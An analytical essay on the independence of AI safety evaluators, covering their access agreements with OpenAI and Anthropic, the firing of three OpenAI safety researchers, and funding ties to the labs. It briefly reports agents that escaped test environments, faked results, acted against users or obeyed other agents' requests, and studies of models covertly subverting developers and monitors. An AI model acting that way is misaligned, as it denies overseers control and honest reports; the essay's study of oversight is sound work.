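Other evidence besides the Hugging Face report shows that evaluators can publish findings a lab would rather keep private. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, which led some people to call for new regulation. Anthropic was then discussing a larger role for METR inside the company, which METR could have lost by publishing.

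METR accepted much tighter terms for other work at OpenAI. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report published by CNA, describes unusually deep access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building.

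In return, METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI received all 61 pages, could redact sensitive information from the summary, and could bar them from mentioning the redactions. A complete account of the weaknesses in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to evade it, so some secrecy was justified. But readers of the summary can't tell whether the omissions protect the system or the company. The summary disclosed that the two organisations had found several vulnerabilities and hadn't verified OpenAI's claim to have fixed them. They expect more openness next time.

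### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators much more access. Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, so their staff would work inside the company with continuing access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September that his company would do the same and promised "employee-like access".

Anthropic has chosen staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models act in line with human values. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic itself will pay for this because it considers the work urgent, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The company acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

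OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will put a team of six inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if that is the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts weaken its conclusions.

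These publication terms are better than those in the 2025 contract excerpts because they rule out the worst reason for cutting a finding, that it is unfavourable. Anyone enforcing that rule would still have to work out whether a finding was cut for being unfavourable or for being confidential, and many findings are both. If a monitoring tool misses a third of the cases that matter, OpenAI might reasonably treat that figure as a security secret and also prefer that it not be published.

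Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for three weeks. Apollo can look for the gap in the records and publish if it finds one. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

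The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and a careful evaluator would want a second source anyway. But that source is often the company's own records. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

The other three agreements differ. METR will choose its own priorities but examine only one training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind so far. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's October proposal, which would ideally have given outsiders about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee doing similar work. Transluce will use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's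 researchers and publish some of what it learns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Critics say none of this amounts to employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. She says this matters because employees tell outsiders what they have missed. Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of a team and choose which staff they meet.

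OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The labs are understandably worried about giving more access, because an evaluator who works with several of them could pass one company's secrets to another, deliberately or not.

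Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that OpenAI is running the pilot voluntarily, and should also say plainly that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right. The pilot gives evaluators more time than they had in earlier work and, in Apollo's case, a clearer right to publish criticism.

| Work for OpenAI | Access | What the evaluator can publish | Can it mention redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
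| ARC Evals (now METR) on GPT-4, 2023 | Early versions, no further training | Nothing without permission | Not applicable |
| METR and Redwood on monitoring, July–August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff for three weeks | A broad summary | No |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, July–August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers over six days | A full report, minus any non-public information that OpenAI removes | Yes, usually in agreed wording |
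| Apollo on models that subvert control, from November 2026 | Selected models, records and staff for four months | Two reports, with no cuts made only because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, including their effect on the conclusions |

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators can only report what insiders let them learn, so it matters how a lab treats employees who talk to them. OpenAI fired three safety researchers on 1 October 2026, and two of them link the decision to their contact with evaluators.

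Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He adds that talking to METR was his job, and that he believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

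Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denies doing. In their published letter, the three say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, a Russian article based on an Associated Press report.

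OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says the three mishandled sensitive information and denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It also says it generally keeps employment matters private, so nobody outside can check.

The Wall Street Journal's sources said the suspected leak was to an outside safety organisation, so both sides seem to agree that contact with outsiders was at issue. They disagree about whether the contact broke the rules and whether it was the real reason OpenAI acted. Balesni could have removed everything he thought sensitive and still shared something OpenAI considered secret. OpenAI could also have found a genuine breach and pursued it harder because the people involved were inconvenient.

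The dismissals may make other employees more careful whichever account is true. According to CNBC, Balesni says that former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their personal phones for messages to outside organisations. His claim is second-hand, and he is in dispute with the company. But an employee who can't tell what the three did wrong has a reason to tell evaluators as little as possible.

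The letter therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls this a key early test of the company's good faith. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

The November agreements partly meet the request. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), but OpenAI didn't. For employees on Apollo's approved list, talking to an evaluator is now clearly part of the job. But if anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This makes it hard for an engineer who isn't on the list to raise a problem discreetly, which matters most for the problems managers least want to discuss.

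OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the evidence for the dismissals since October. California has sued the company over what the state calls a loss of control of its agents and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The case may be unrelated to the three researchers, but lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, which is how the public learned that tobacco lawyers were choosing research projects.

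### Working alongside the lab's staff

An outside evaluator who spends four months embedded in a lab's office learns what to ask for and whom to ask, but also makes friends there and may come to see problems as the staff do. Transformer reported that Bay Area safety researchers already have close friends at the labs, so an evaluator may know the people she is assessing before she arrives.

There is some evidence that contact with staff helps evaluators. During the Hugging Face investigation, a researcher told the team that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with one another in certain cases, which might explain why the agents obeyed requests on the message board. Wijk and colleagues couldn't investigate this explanation because it was out of scope, but they published it. An evaluator who had only the transcripts might not have thought of it.

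The clearest potential conflict of interest involves Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks much like ordinary contracting. Goodfire's refusal to sell suggests that it values its independence, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the programme's rules.

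The effect of closeness to lab staff would be hard to detect, because an evaluator who has come to share the staff's view is no longer holding anything back. One test would be to give the same transcripts to an embedded team and to researchers with no ties to the lab, and ask each group how serious the behaviour was. If the embedded team consistently judged it less serious, closeness might be the reason, though the team might also understand the transcripts better. The lab would have to agree to share the transcripts with both groups.

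## Does charitable funding free critics from the labs?

METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face attack without taking OpenAI's money because donors already paid their staff. Donations let a group criticise a lab and still pay its employees. But one funder supplies most of the money for AI safety work, and a growing proportion may come from people whose wealth is in Anthropic or OpenAI stock. Nobody seems to have documented a donor dropping a group for criticising a lab. The worry is that groups censor themselves because they can guess what their funders would rather not read.

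### Who pays for AI safety work?

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026.

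The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives rough figures for the main funders. The 2026 amounts are forecasts.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker that relies mainly on Moskovitz and Tuna | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60m | $350m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Vehicle for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35m | $30m |
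| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit that also invests | $30m | $100m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and his wife, Wendy | $10m | $20m |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250m |

By these figures, Coefficient supplied about 75% of the six funders' money in 2025 and will supply about 57% in 2026. The numbers are best guesses. The Longview forecast, for instance, doubles what Longview had moved by June. The table also counts some money twice, when one funder gives through another, and leaves out governments.

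At least four of the six have some tie to a frontier lab through their main donor or their assets, though such a tie is much weaker than direct funding from a lab. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook long before its parent company, Meta, was competing to build the most capable AI. Critics don't seem to accuse Coefficient of protecting Meta and are more interested in Anthropic. According to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025), Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle that reinvests the returns. They won't get richer if Anthropic does well, but the vehicle will have more to give away.

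The largest sums are still promises. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledge at about $37.8 billion in March 2026, assuming that each founder owned 1.8% of a company worth $380 billion. By June investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Gamboa, 2026, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*), which would raise the pledge to about $96 billion if the founders' stakes were unchanged. The money exists only on paper until the founders sell shares, and the pledge names no recipients.

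In February Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. Dozens of them, and perhaps hundreds, have probably signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of their income, though the pledge isn't legally binding.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has projected that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees will together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that spending 10% of that each year would add nearly $40 billion to annual giving, if both companies go public as planned. Only some of it would go to AI safety, since many of these donors also care about malaria and animal welfare, but even 3% would be over $1 billion a year, as much as Coefficient now expects to spend on AI safety.

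Money tied to lab shares would also shrink if the shares fell, as TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out. A serious AI accident could therefore cut the budgets of the groups best able to investigate it.

### How donors could pass the dependence on

Transformer's concern is that Anthropic's employees will probably fund groups that run evaluations for its safety policy or do alignment research, because this work makes the company look responsible. Groups that want Anthropic to stop, such as PauseAI, probably won't get much. An essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum the same month, which the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises, describes a loop in which effective altruism sends people to AI companies, the companies make them rich, and they give their money to the organisations that assess those companies. Nobody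 planned this, and every donor may be sincere.

The essay mostly describes a selection effect, much like a company funding academics whose topics already suit it. Groups that test models for the labs would grow faster than groups that campaign for a halt, so the public would hear more from the testers even if nobody censored themselves. It would be self-censorship if the testers concluded that a lab should halt a project but left that out of their report to keep their donors.

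The pressure on the testers would come more from the donors' reaction than from the share price. If the testers expected $20 million in donations over the next decade from people who hold Anthropic shares, a report that knocked 1% off Anthropic's value might cost them $200,000. A 10% chance that the report would drive all those donors away would be an expected loss of $2 million.

Some evidence suggests that charities adjust what they tell donors. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, whose writer has worked with major donors for years, says it is fairly common for people to present a project with one goal as though it served another that the donor cares about. It also quotes James Özden, who works at a foundation, as finding that people agree with his ideas more than they used to and even laugh at his jokes. Both observations are about donors in general, partly from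 animal charities, and neither concerns withheld criticism of a lab.

The post also reports that most Anthropic employees would rather give through a fund manager they trust than choose charities themselves. This should help critics, because a professional would choose the recipients instead of the lab's staff. But a commenter replied that there are few funds, that the AI ones coordinate heavily, and that relying on them concentrates power in a few dozen people. If one fund rejects a group, the others may agree.

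Relying on one funder can be precarious even without a dispute. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Coefficient gave Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025 and has since recommended more than $70 million over two years. Redwood's tax filing doesn't explain the drop, which could be an ordinary break between grants. Even so, any organisation whose income varies this much has good reason to care what its main funder thinks.

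### The charge against Coefficient Giving

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she says that Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and that it did so "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She writes that she now knows this was the motive but doesn't explain how she knows.

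Coefficient doesn't seem to have answered her directly. It told Transformer that it increasingly works with donors other than Good Ventures, and gave the example of more than $300 million raised for global health. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, came closer to answering when Smith told him that some people see Coefficient as the "Anthropic Foundation". He replied that it definitely isn't, and that he didn't think it had the same personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI that others have.

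Berger's answer is less convincing because Coefficient's main donors have owned part of Anthropic. But Elmore's evidence is a rejection, and funders reject groups for many reasons. Coefficient says it turns down many good proposals. As one reader told Elmore, a funder may decline because it strongly opposes a group or because it thinks the group fell just short.

Coefficient Giving admits that its donors' preferences affect what it funds. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it says that Good Ventures sometimes turns down grants that Coefficient considers outstanding. Its example is conservative policy groups, so the only preference it describes is political. In the same post, Coefficient concedes that it and Good Ventures account for a large share of the field's funding, and it invites other donors to correct the two organizations' blind spots.

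Elmore's funders also complicate her argument. They include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away Tallinn's money. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic and profits when it grows, yet he funds people who want to stop it. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, his priorities include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI.

### Which groups refuse the money?

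Organisations that judge the labs have adopted very different rules, and some have published none.

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Donations from lab employees |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses, but uses free model credits | Refuses |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses from companies that build frontier AI | Refuses at present |
| Epoch AI | Accepts for commissioned work | Its funding page states no rule |
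| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No published policy on employee donations as of March 2026 | No published policy as of March 2026 |

METR has tightened its rule on donations from people at AI labs. In an earlier post, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by, or at the direction of, a frontier lab's employee, a change that came as lab employees were gaining much more money to donate.

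The rule on the donation page doesn't mention pooled funds. METR lists Longview's pooled funds among its supporters, and Transformer expects Longview to receive money from Anthropic employees. If an employee gave Longview $1 million and Longview's staff decided on their own to pass it to METR, the employee wouldn't have directed the donation. METR would still be receiving Anthropic wealth, but it would have little reason to please a donor who may not know where the money went.

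Epoch AI, by contrast, accepts work from labs and discloses it. Its *Our funding* page lists paid or joint projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Before agreeing to a project, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence. It also promises to disclose industry sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data. This promise matters because Epoch failed to disclose OpenAI's role in FrontierMath in time. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, which gives it a small stake in the industry it measures.

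By its own figures, Epoch depends much more on Coefficient than on any lab. Coefficient gave about 98% of the $26.7 million in large donations Epoch lists for 2026. Coefficient says many of its top grantees want to get only a minority of their money from any single source, and Epoch is far from that.

Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which the Tarbell Center publishes. Transformer disclosed this and still printed Elmore's accusation against Coefficient. Fear of losing a funder didn't stop Transformer from publishing this article, but one article can't show how often journalists hold back.

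Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 required outside bodies reviewing its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company, according to Transformer. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has a section on choosing external reviewers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February revision, co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He has noted that Anthropic's employees have many friends in AI safety and "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might review the company.

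A donation from an Anthropic employee probably isn't a financial interest in Anthropic in the ordinary sense. A reviewer could own no shares in the company and still depend on donors who own many. The hope of a future donation would be even harder to regulate, since it leaves no record. Karnofsky also points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, that Anthropic has always been able to revise the policy, so the requirement lasts only as long as the company wants it.

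### The case of SaferAI

SaferAI scores twelve companies on how well they manage risk. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI's main funder is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and is an observer on its board. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI, including on its rating method. If money from an Anthropic investor made SaferAI more lenient, Anthropic's scores should look generous.

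SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first, but has lowered the company's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9, then to the equivalent of 1.7. The article describes three downgrades, but the scores it gives show only two. It also puts Coefficient's total giving since 2011 at about $336 million, while Smith's figure is $7 billion. Its account of SaferAI's funding and scores therefore needs to be checked against SaferAI's own records.

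If the scores are right, they are some evidence of independence, because a rater trying to please Anthropic could have left them unchanged. But a company may care more about its rank than its score. Suppose SaferAI made its criteria stricter and Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.7 while its nearest rival fell from 1.6 to 1.3. Anthropic's lead would grow despite its lower score, and it could still advertise that it came first.

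Comparing SaferAI's ranking with someone else's is a better test. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index gave no company more than a C+ but also favoured Anthropic, which led in five of the index's six areas, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Seven experts graded the companies and the institute averaged their marks. This agreement makes it less likely that Tallinn's money explains SaferAI's ranking, but Tallinn also co-founded the institute, so a ranking by people with no connection to him would be stronger evidence.

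### Might the donors want hard scrutiny?

Some lab employees might pay for criticism that their employer would find uncomfortable. Many people at Anthropic joined because they fear what AI could do, and many lab employees backed the petition about pacing the frontier. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer he would be very enthusiastic if lab employees used their money to improve their own industry. But he thought they would struggle to resist competitive pressures unless something held the whole industry to account.

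Donors with Anthropic shares have an obvious reason to fund scrutiny of OpenAI, whether or not they want any of Anthropic. Redwood's part in the Hugging Face investigation shows that a Coefficient grantee can embarrass OpenAI, but Coefficient is suspected of favouring Anthropic, so this is weak evidence that charitable funding frees critics from the labs. A harsh report on Anthropic by a group that depends on Anthropic wealth would be much stronger evidence, but no clear example has appeared. METR's November assessment of Anthropic doesn't count, because METR refuses donations from Anthropic's employees.

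Other funders are entering the field. METR's supporters include the Pew and Packard foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a contract with the European AI Office. FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025 from funders including Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But some of the new money, most clearly the OpenAI Foundation's, dilutes Coefficient's influence while tying the field more closely to the labs. Public money isn't always separate from private philanthropy either. The US National Science Foundation ran its $10.9 million AI safety programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

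Charitable money can also make individuals less dependent on the labs. Coefficient has been encouraging grantees to raise salaries to compete for staff, and its Project Tailwind looks for people, including current frontier lab employees, to found new safety organisations. The new graduate whose only other offer came from a university risked losing $200,000 a year by annoying a lab. A non-profit offer of $220,000 would halve that potential loss, though he might still have to consider what the non-profit's donors want.

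### What can be checked so far

The Effective Altruism Forum essay made predictions for the five years to 2031, and the available figures allow an early look at each.

It predicted that wealth from Anthropic shares would supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety non-profits. This almost certainly hasn't happened yet. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that staff at Coefficient expected about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 to come from Good Ventures. The bulletin's forecasts for the six main funders total $1.75 billion, so subtracting Good Ventures' $1 billion and the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million leaves about $500 million, or 29%. Even if all of that came from Anthropic shares, Anthropic wealth would supply less than 40% of the total, unless some of Good Ventures' money also comes from gains on its own Anthropic stake.

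The essay also predicted that funding for groups that recommend binding limits on AI development would grow more slowly than average. The bulletin implies that the six main funders' giving will more than triple between 2025 and 2026. PauseAI US had a budget of $440,000 and hoped to raise $1 million in 2026, and even reaching that goal would mean slower growth than the funders' total. Tallinn's fund, which is more willing than most to support such groups, expects to give about the same as before. These figures fit the prediction, but one small group and one donor's budget can't show that anyone is avoiding critics.

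The prediction about METR is harder to test. The essay predicted that METR's budget would grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR found substantial money from governments or from outside the industry. METR had revenue of $13.6 million in 2025 and an operating budget of $8.2 million, according to Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an automated summary that may contain errors. METR already has government and foundation money, so the exception may apply however its budget changes. If its budget does grow slowly, the cause could be METR's refusal of donations from lab employees rather than donors' reluctance to give.

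The essayist said the argument would be proved wrong if most of the field's funding came from outside the industry and non-profits' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic. The first condition may already hold if Moskovitz's Facebook fortune counts as outside money. No non-profit's finding has yet led to a binding limit on Anthropic.

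## Which parts of the labs' conduct go unexamined, and is fear the reason?

Most of the evaluators and grantees described so far study models. They measure what a system can do, how it misbehaves and how well its safeguards hold. Checking the company behind a model means asking whether it keeps its promises, what it wants from politicians, how it treats its staff and who controls it. Fewer outsiders seem to do this, although nobody appears to have counted them.

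A lab has more reason to resent scrutiny of its conduct than scrutiny of its models. Someone who reports a broken promise is accusing the lab's executives, whereas a new jailbreak is a fault its engineers can fix. If fear keeps people who depend on labs quiet, it should suppress scrutiny of companies more than scrutiny of models. But several explanations that don't involve fear predict the same pattern.

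### Who watches the companies?

The Midas Project, a non-profit that calls itself a watchdog, checks whether labs keep their commitments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI published its framework in May, promising to place every new model in a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

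Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI released three models, including GPT-6 Astra, without giving them a tier. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken California's AI safety law at least three times, and each violation can cost up to $1 million. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It assessed the models under an older framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control.

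The framework came out in May and the first model without tiers in June, but the accusation seems to have reached the press only in mid-September. Secrecy can't explain the three-month delay, because anyone could have found the missing tiers.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, with experts grading companies on governance and openness as well as technical safety. The July 2026 edition found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute surveys the companies, so it needs some cooperation from them. Five leading companies answered the survey for the first time in the previous edition, according to the institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).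 A company that disliked its grade could stop answering, but the institute doesn't seem to have gone easy on companies for that reason, since in July xAI fell from fourth place to seventh with a failing grade.

Other critics work from public records. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by campaigners, grades OpenAI against the 2025 agreement with California's attorney general that allowed it to restructure. It reports that nine of the 11 directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit meant to control the company, also sit on the company's board. It also reports that Sam Altman personally holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Some of this material came out only because Elon Musk sued OpenAI and the court made the company hand over documents.

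Academics do this work too. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) map how the industry interferes with regulation. They include researchers at universities in Dublin, Pittsburgh and Delft, and one with no institution. Public Citizen, one of the older campaign groups, accused AI companies of hypocrisy in August 2026 for warning about cyberattacks after blocking regulation (Common Dreams, *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, 2026). The AI Now Institute takes no money from corporate donors, including the technology companies it studies.

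Journalists cover all these subjects and are often the only people who can report on how labs treat their staff, because employees talk to them. Reporters need interviews and inside sources, and some have closer ties to the labs. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* opens with the columnist's disclosure that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

| Who | What they examine | What they need from the labs |
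|---|---|---|
| Midas Project | Promises and compliance with the law | Published documents, and former employees who will talk |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices, governance, openness | Published documents and survey answers |
| *OpenAI Report Card* | OpenAI's board and its agreement with California | Public records and court documents |
| Birhane and colleagues | Industry influence on regulation | Probably nothing for this topic |
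| AI Now Institute | Technology companies' practices and products | No money, by its own rule |
| Journalists | All of these, especially treatment of staff | Interviews and inside sources |

The bluntest critics are mostly those who need least from the labs, but they may have chosen independence because they were already critical. AI Now presumably refuses corporate money because it wants to criticise corporations, and a group that admired the labs would have less reason for such a rule. There are also exceptions, such as METR, which needs access to unreleased models but has still published findings that embarrassed the labs that provided it.

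A critic can also be independent of one lab but depend on allies of another. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, makes this charge against organisations that warn about AI. If he is right, we would expect them to criticise Anthropic less harshly than its rivals. SaferAI's ratings don't settle the question. The group, whose main funder led an early investment in Anthropic, ranks the company first but has lowered its score.

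### What became of AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch, the project that did most to track several labs' conduct at once, was the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. He launched it in April 2024 and described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as unincorporated, unfunded and unaffiliated. One reader thanked him, saying that people had discussed the idea for a while but nobody had been willing to go through the pain of building the site.

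He had wanted public attention but realised a few weeks before the launch that he wouldn't get it. He launched anyway, largely to find out whether he should continue. He was also looking for an institution to house the project.

The site's scorecard mostly rated companies on how they prepared for dangerous models, but Stein-Perlman also kept pages on their promises, integrity and lobbying. In May 2024 he argued that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to help choose the company's directors, might be powerless, and asked the company to publish the details. The post became his highest-scoring one about any lab on the Effective Altruism Forum. Votes there are anonymous, so readers could approve of criticising Anthropic without being identified.

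Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard of AI companies from scratch in May 2025. The best company scored 70% for doing and sharing safety research, but none scored above 8% for preparing for models that scheme against their developers, or above 5% for protecting its models from the most capable thieves. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he said he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. When an Anthropic employee asked why the site showed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than any existing substitute.

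At the same time he started a second site to check what companies claimed about their own tests for dangerous capabilities. AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* describes this as "approximately the only analysis" of those tests he knew of. Companies had published the test reports, so secrecy doesn't explain this gap either. In June he concluded that the reports mostly didn't support the companies' claims.

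His last big survey of company conduct was *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025). It lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies caught lobbying against a part of the European Union's AI Act that they seem to have avoided opposing in public. He calls OpenAI's letter against SB 53 "wrong/deceitful". Anthropic supported SB 53 but, in his view, basically opposed any regulation that went beyond transparency. He used only public information and suspected the companies were even more hostile to regulation in private.

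That month Stein-Perlman also posted a notice that he was no longer maintaining the site, though he might return or hand it to someone else. He gave no reason. He later wrote on his forum profile that he was researching donation opportunities.

Fear probably isn't why he stopped, since he was calling OpenAI deceitful under his own name that same month. The public good problem seems a likelier explanation. Many people found the site useful, but one person did the work, and nobody seems to have taken over when he moved on.

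The least examined parts of the labs' conduct fall into two groups. The first is private lobbying, most disputes with staff, and what managers knew before an incident, which outsiders can't see unless someone leaks or a government or court demands documents. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The second is conduct that can be checked from public documents but is tedious to check, such as whether a 50-page test report fulfils the promise it is supposed to. If fear matters anywhere, it should matter in this second group, because the information is available and anyone who publishes a finding has to attach their name to it.

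### Why counting critics can't settle it

At least five things other than fear could explain missing criticism. Critics may avoid the labs or leave the field. Researchers may agree with the labs, or they may think that talking privately to a lab's staff achieves more than complaining publicly. Journals and funders may reward technical papers and ignore work like AI Lab Watch. Or researchers may not know enough, as members of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research complained in their 2026 survey.

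Checking whether dependent people criticise less may not be a reliable test for fear. In an invented example of 100 researchers, half need something from a lab.

| | Criticised a lab's conduct this year | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depend on a lab | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Don't depend on one | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Only 10% of the dependent researchers criticised a lab, compared with 40% of the others. This fits Orpheus16's 2024 claim that only people who have given up on lab jobs criticise the labs strongly, but at least three explanations would predict exactly these numbers.

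In one case, 20 independent researchers and 20 who depend on the labs have each found something worth criticising. All 20 independent researchers publish. Of those who depend on the labs, five publish and 15 delete their drafts because they are afraid.

In another, nobody is afraid and everyone publishes what they think. Twenty-five of the 100 think badly of the labs. Twenty of them turned down lab money and jobs for that reason, and the other five took the money and criticised the labs anyway.

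The last possible explanation is how researchers spent their time. In this case, everyone who looks closely at a lab's conduct finds something to criticise, but 45 of the dependent researchers never opened a lobbying record because they spent the year testing models, which was what their compute credits were for. Five dependent researchers and 20 independent ones did look at lobbying records.

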